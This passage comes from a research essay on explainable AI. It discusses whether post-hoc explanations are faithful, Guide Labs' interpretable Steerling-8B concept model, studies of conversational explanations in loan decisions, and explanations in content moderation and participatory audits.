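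Part of their case turns Rudin's argument about imitations into a definition, under which every post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That definition leaves out explanations that are reliable about one thing. Someone who deletes the heading and runs the file many times can learn how the heading affects the verdict, even though the rest of the model remains opaque.

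Verification has a clear advantage when outcomes are available. Without access to the model's internals, a firm could check the assistant's verdicts on a few hundred past employees against records of who left. If the verdicts were right only 60% of the time, the firm would have a good reason not to use them, however sensible the explanations looked.

The model for predicting recovery of consciousness shows why verification may not be enough. Its developers had checked it on patients from Beijing and Guangzhou. A doctor at a different kind of hospital would have to test it again or find a reason to expect the same performance, and such a reason is an explanation. The problem is worse for a general-purpose assistant, because managers keep giving it new tasks and new kinds of file. Certification also mainly involves experts. An employee who learns that the assistant is 90% accurate still does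 not know why they lost the place, or whether their case was among the 10% it got wrong.

### When a suitable explanation is false

Suppose the firm tells the employee that a shorter commute would have changed the verdict. The explanation is brief, free of jargon and contrastive, and it names something the employee could change. But it is false, because only the heading affected the verdict. The employee moves closer to the office and receives the same verdict a year later.

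This explanation fails on van Fraassen's theory because the commute, though it was ninety minutes, did not make the verdict any more probable. In Achinstein's terms, a manager who gave this explanation has explained badly if they believed it, and has only pretended to explain if they knew it was wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues would call the explanation unsafe to act on.

For Nyrup and Robinson, whether the explanation was good depends on its purpose. It was bad if it was meant to help the employee get a different verdict, because it led to a false inference, but good if its only purpose was to give the employee a story they could accept. Nyrup and Robinson openly accept such results. In their example, a comatose patient's relatives believe in astrology and want only a coherent account of the illness, so an explanation based on the stars would count as good in that context.

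They add that people nearly always want an account that is true as well as coherent, and that medical ethics generally requires doctors to tell patients the truth. They think it is better to argue about the purpose directly than to hide the disagreement in a definition of "explanation". This is reasonable when everyone involved can take part in the argument, but it gives weak protection to an employee whose firm chooses the purpose without announcing it. The firm would be more constrained if it had to state beforehand what its explanations should enable employees to do, because others could then test whether the explanations succeeded.

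An unfaithful explanation sometimes serves its purpose. A person who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying the 1 can still predict many of its sums. A manager who reads the assistant's stated reasons can learn something about why people resign, even if those reasons had no influence on the assistant. The first explanation works as a rule for prediction and the second as an argument about employees, but neither would be an acceptable answer to the employee who asks what produced the verdict.

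Pragmatism makes faithfulness easier to achieve because an explanation has less to get right. A complete account of the verdict would involve billions of parameters. An explanation of why the assistant wrote "likely" with the heading and "unlikely" without it can omit nearly all of them and still be true, as long as it doesn't name a false cause.

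## Trials of alternatives: interpretable training and interactive explanation

An explanation is less likely to name a false cause if the model computes its answer from the items the explanation lists, as Rudin's interpretable models do. Moshkovitz and colleagues knew of no such design for large language models, but the company Guide Labs published a partial one in August 2026. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe training Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to pass its computation through a list of concepts before it outputs a word.

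Other researchers keep the same model but change how people receive explanations, letting them ask questions, discuss a decision with others or correct the system. Any of these approaches might make explanations more faithful, make them easier to use, or give people more power to change the outcome, but success at one does not imply success at the others.

### Training a model on labelled concepts

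To create the labels, Guide Labs first split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had another language model, Mistral Small, tag each passage for features such as topic, purpose and tone. A program grouped similar tags, Mistral Small named the groups, and the team merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then applied the labels to the main training text of 1.2 trillion tokens.

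An ordinary language model converts its final activation directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first passes the activation through a concept module, which rewrites it as a sum of directions, one for each active concept. About a quarter of the concepts have labels from the list, and the model learns the rest without labels. A residual holds whatever the concepts leave out. Training penalises the model for failing to detect a passage's labelled concepts and for overlap between labelled and unlabelled ones. It also switches off random parts of the residual so that the model relies on it less.

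Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask, and the model learns to restore them. It generates answers the same way, in blocks of 64 tokens. Because the model is trained on masked text, a tool that masks words to see what changes avoids much of the problem of giving it unfamiliar input.

Steerling-8B's input scores come from Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path from the mask to the actual word as within the model's training distribution, but training included only the two endpoints. The scores also compare a word with its absence, so they can't show how rewording the input would affect the output.

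### One score and five conditions

The score for each possible token is a sum:

score = a₁(d₁ · w) + a₂(d₂ · w) + … + residual

Here aᵢ is how active concept i is, dᵢ is its direction, and w holds the output layer's weights for that token. Suppose Steerling-8B is reading the personnel file and is about to write "likely". With invented labels, the score for that word might be

1.2 ("employee turnover") + 0.5 ("career advancement") − 0.3 (an unlabelled concept) + 0.6 (residual) = 2.0

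Removing "employee turnover" subtracts 1.2 from the score for "likely", so the predicted score is 0.8. Because the model computes the score as a sum, this prediction must be correct if the other terms stay fixed. The effect on the answer depends on other words' scores. If "unlikely" were the only alternative and kept its score of 1.5, the probability of "likely" would fall from about 62% to 33%.

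This precision is easy to overrate. The residual is whatever the concepts leave out, so the sum would be exact even if every label were nonsense, just as the corrections in an attribution graph guarantee a match with the original model. The sum is informative only if the residual is small and the labels are accurate. Madsen and colleagues recognise this, and they call a model inherently interpretable only if its training secures five conditions:

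| Condition | What it requires | How Guide Labs tried to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The items that receive scores are part of the computation that produces the output | The concept module sits directly before the output layer |
| Agreement | The scores predict the effect of a change, within a stated tolerance, before anyone makes it | The output score is a sum of the concepts' contributions |
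| Validity | The changes are of a kind that the model met in training | Training masks words at random |
| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes what its concept encodes | Training uses passages with concept labels |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | Training discourages reliance on the residual |

A model can meet the conditions about cause and effect and still mislead its users. In the paper's example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Removing the concept has exactly the predicted effect, but the label doesn't show users that gender played a part. "Career advancement" could carry information about age in the same way, so the lawyer in the personnel case would still need to test altered files.

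Coverage also overstates how much of the output comes from labelled concepts, because it counts unlabelled ones too. In the final version of Steerling-8B, trained to follow instructions, labelled and unlabelled concepts together made up 89% of the output score on average, by a measure that ignores plus and minus signs. In the worked case, the labelled concepts contribute 1.7, the unlabelled one 0.3 and the residual 0.6, so coverage would be 77%, although the labelled concepts supply only 65%. To find out what an unlabelled concept means, somebody has to study it after training, much as researchers do with the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Guide Labs considered removing the residual, which would have raised coverage to 100%, but kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

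Madsen and colleagues make clear that the guarantee covers only specified questions. The module shows how much "employee turnover" added to the score for "likely", but a conventional, opaque network computes how active that concept is. The system can also retrieve training passages that resemble an answer, but there is no claim that those passages influenced the answer.

### Checking the labels

Mistral Small wrote the labels and also did most of the checking. It gave the labels that the smaller model had applied to new passages an average score of 2.94 on a five-point scale, where 3 means a concept is moderately present. People who rated small samples at earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small's.

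A study with human raters gives more independent evidence. Nine people read lists of words typical of passages that shared a label, but did not see the label itself. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and called the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the lists without knowing where each name came from. The pipeline's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and at most 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts.

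The labels therefore describe the annotated text fairly well. To test whether they also describe the directions inside the trained model, Guide Labs again used Mistral Small, which compared a sample of labels with the tokens that each concept promotes most strongly. The final model scored an average of 3.81 out of 5. The overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts nearly doubled in the last stage of training, when the model learned to follow instructions, so an unlabelled concept may now produce part of an effect that a reader would attribute to a labelled one.

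### The cost in performance

Before it was trained to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024, averaged 57.8%. Madsen and colleagues summarise this as within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. The gap is wider for the version that follows instructions, which is closer to a chat assistant. It averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average of five other models.

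The concept module may not be the cause, because the other models also differ in data, design and computing power. The Guide Labs team also identified its own mistakes, such as masking too many words late in training and including too little mathematics and code.

The module's effect is clearer in a controlled comparison, in which the team trained series of smaller models with and without it, using both gap-filling and ordinary next-token prediction, across three orders of magnitude of computing power. The penalty from adding the module did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. However, the list of concepts was the same length at every scale, so the module's share of all parameters fell from about 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B. If more capable models need much longer lists, the penalty may not stay so low.

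Guide Labs developed Steerling-8B and ran all these tests itself, and the model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even so, the results weaken the assumption that a language model must be trained as an opaque system and explained afterwards.

### Editing a concept

Because each concept has its own direction, a developer can strengthen or weaken it without retraining the model. This could give people some control over the output as well as an explanation of it. In the first attempt, made after the main stage of training, the team tried to add 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's text, but about a third never became active, however much the team strengthened them. Training had not included such edits, so they failed the validity condition.

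The team then briefly trained the model to respond to edits. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. The combined score was 1.15, about the same as the earlier version scored when a prompt named the concept. The test also measured only how well the model could add a concept, whereas an employee who objects to a verdict would usually want an influence removed.

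Steerling-8B improves faithfulness for the questions it covers, provided that the labels are right, and it gives developers a new control. It is less clear that a manager could use either. The paper's human study tested concept names, but not whether a list of contributions helps anyone make or challenge a decision.

### Explanations that answer questions

Researchers had tried to make explanations easier to explore before chat assistants became common. In *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) turned Achinstein's theory into software. They started from an IBM demonstration in which a bank's neural network refuses a loan to a customer, John, and a post-hoc method identifies which of his details fell outside the acceptable range. In their version, users could click on a term such as "inquiry" to open a page answering general questions about it, including why, how and what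 for. Software had assembled the answers from about 60 web pages.

The researchers tested the two versions on 97 online participants, who answered seven questions about the case. People with the interactive version gave more correct answers (p = 0.036), even though the others could search the web. They also found it more cumbersome and were no more satisfied. Most of the questions tested background knowledge, such as how an account becomes delinquent, and the researchers had written five of them so that answering required exploring several pages. The tool therefore made information easier to find, but it did not make the account of the refusal more faithful or give John a new way to change the decision.

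A conversation could let people ask for what they need in their own words. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision. One group saw only the prediction. A second could open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including SHAP scores, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a what-if tool for editing the applicant's details. The other three groups got the same explanations through a chat. One chat offered fixed options, another also compared the explanations with the participant's own reasons, and the last used GPT-4 to answer questions in free text.

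| Explanation | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with fixed options | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chat that addressed their own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
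| Chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

With every kind of explanation, people gave up correct answers far more often. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and no group reached the 70% it could have scored by always accepting the prediction. The GPT-4 group did worst at keeping correct answers, significantly worse than the dashboard group. It was also worse than every other group with explanations at identifying which details most affected the AI's predictions. Compared with the dashboard, the chats took longer and did not significantly improve understanding, trust or reliance.

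He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. People who thought they understood the system better tended to rely on it too much, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Each person's percentages are also imprecise, because the AI made only three mistakes in ten applications. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to their registered plan.

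The what-if tool makes the result a bigger problem for the view that explanation comes from control. Participants could change an applicant's income and see how the prediction changed, which is close to what Pafla and colleagues ask for. But the tool showed them how the AI behaved, when they needed to know whether it was right about the applicant. The tool might be much more useful to an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal, but no applicants took part in the experiment, and nobody could correct the AI.

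Mathur and Desai argue that researchers should study the whole exchange instead of one explanation at a time. In one of their scenarios, a student called Kimi makes the same algebra mistake three times, and an AI tutor gives the same correct explanation each time. Kimi has misunderstood which term to isolate first, and a human tutor would probably notice the pattern and try another approach. A test that rated the tutor's explanation on its own would miss this failure.

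Another scenario shows why smoother conversation can be a risk. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he is travelling with a child and prefers the outdoors, as he mentioned earlier. David can't tell whether these preferences shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant cited them afterwards to justify it. The scenarios are composites based on earlier research, and the paper reports no experiment. Results from He and colleagues suggest that David's problem deserves at least as much attention as Kimi's, because fluent conversation made people less likely to keep a correct answer.

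### Explanations made by a community

Moderation software often removes a post or suspends an account with little explanation, which gives the people affected a reason to work out explanations together. Kou and Gui (2020), in *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, studied players of the online game *League of Legends*, whose developer, Riot Games, used AI to detect and punish toxic behaviour. Penalties ranged from a chat ban to permanent suspension. On Riot's forum, players asked each other what counted as toxic, how the system had reached its decision, and what they could do next.

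This is good evidence that people want more from an explanation than the cause of an output. Other players could supply practical advice and knowledge of the community's standards, which feature attributions do not contain. But they could not inspect the AI, so their accounts of how it worked might be wrong. Players mainly learned the standards of behaviour they had to meet, which is different from gaining a say in how the system applied them.

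Explanations can also change behaviour without any discussion. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), which examines the removal of Arabic posts on Facebook, cites an earlier study in which explanations of removals, whether written by a person or a bot, guided what users did afterwards. This helps a platform that wants people to follow its rules, but not a user who thinks a rule is wrong. The paper argues that users need ways to contest moderation decisions.

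Language models now do some of this work. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combines several models that specialise in particular communities or types of rule violation, and adds post-hoc explanations to their decisions. On 30 Reddit communities that were new to the system, its best versions scored 0.72 and 0.67 on a measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. These scores show that the system can find violations in new communities, but they don't measure whether its explanations help moderators notice mistakes or help users get posts restored.

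Personal filters give users more direct control. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), researchers asked people about AI filters for hateful posts about disability. Some participants liked warnings that named the type of hate, which made them more confident that the filter was not hiding ordinary posts about disability. The paper recommends letting users choose which types to filter. This setting can change what users see, regardless of what they believe about the model. But many participants distrusted AI filters after bad experiences with moderation. A clear category name also does not prove that the filter applied it correctly.

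In another arrangement, people keep the decision and a language model only comments on it. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) tested this for Community Notes, a system in which users add context to potentially misleading posts. The model reviewed people's notes on American political posts and suggested improvements. The researchers found that this feedback can make the system work better if people retain control, and that writers benefited only if they engaged with it. But the feedback was about the quality of the notes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to explain a model's decisions.

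### Taking part in audits and design

People can also help decide what to look for in a system. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), queer community members without auditing training used a list of possible harms and guided questions to examine AI scenarios. They identified concrete harms from their own experience. Auditors could use such knowledge to add features to automated bias tests. In the personnel case, employees might know that a career break or a particular job title can indicate age, and an auditor could vary those details. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and the paper leaves tests on deployed systems to future work.

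Participation in design has a longer record, and *The Right to AI* (2025) reviews nine such projects. One involved patients and clinicians in designing medical AI, and the review credits it with reducing diagnostic bias and increasing trust. Another, WeBuildAI, held workshops with civic groups and produced prototype algorithms. The review concludes that it is still contested whether such projects shift decisions towards the people affected or mostly support existing plans. Even if a workshop improves a system, people may have no right to have their own case corrected.

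Researchers have tested very little of these alternatives with language models in real work. Steerling-8B's results come from benchmarks and a small study of labels. A study by He and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain a separate loan model to online participants, so it did not test a language model's explanations of its own answers. The moderation studies predate current language models, measure detection, collect opinions or give people advice on their own writing. None of these studies recorded whether a language model's next decision changed after people corrected its mistake at work.
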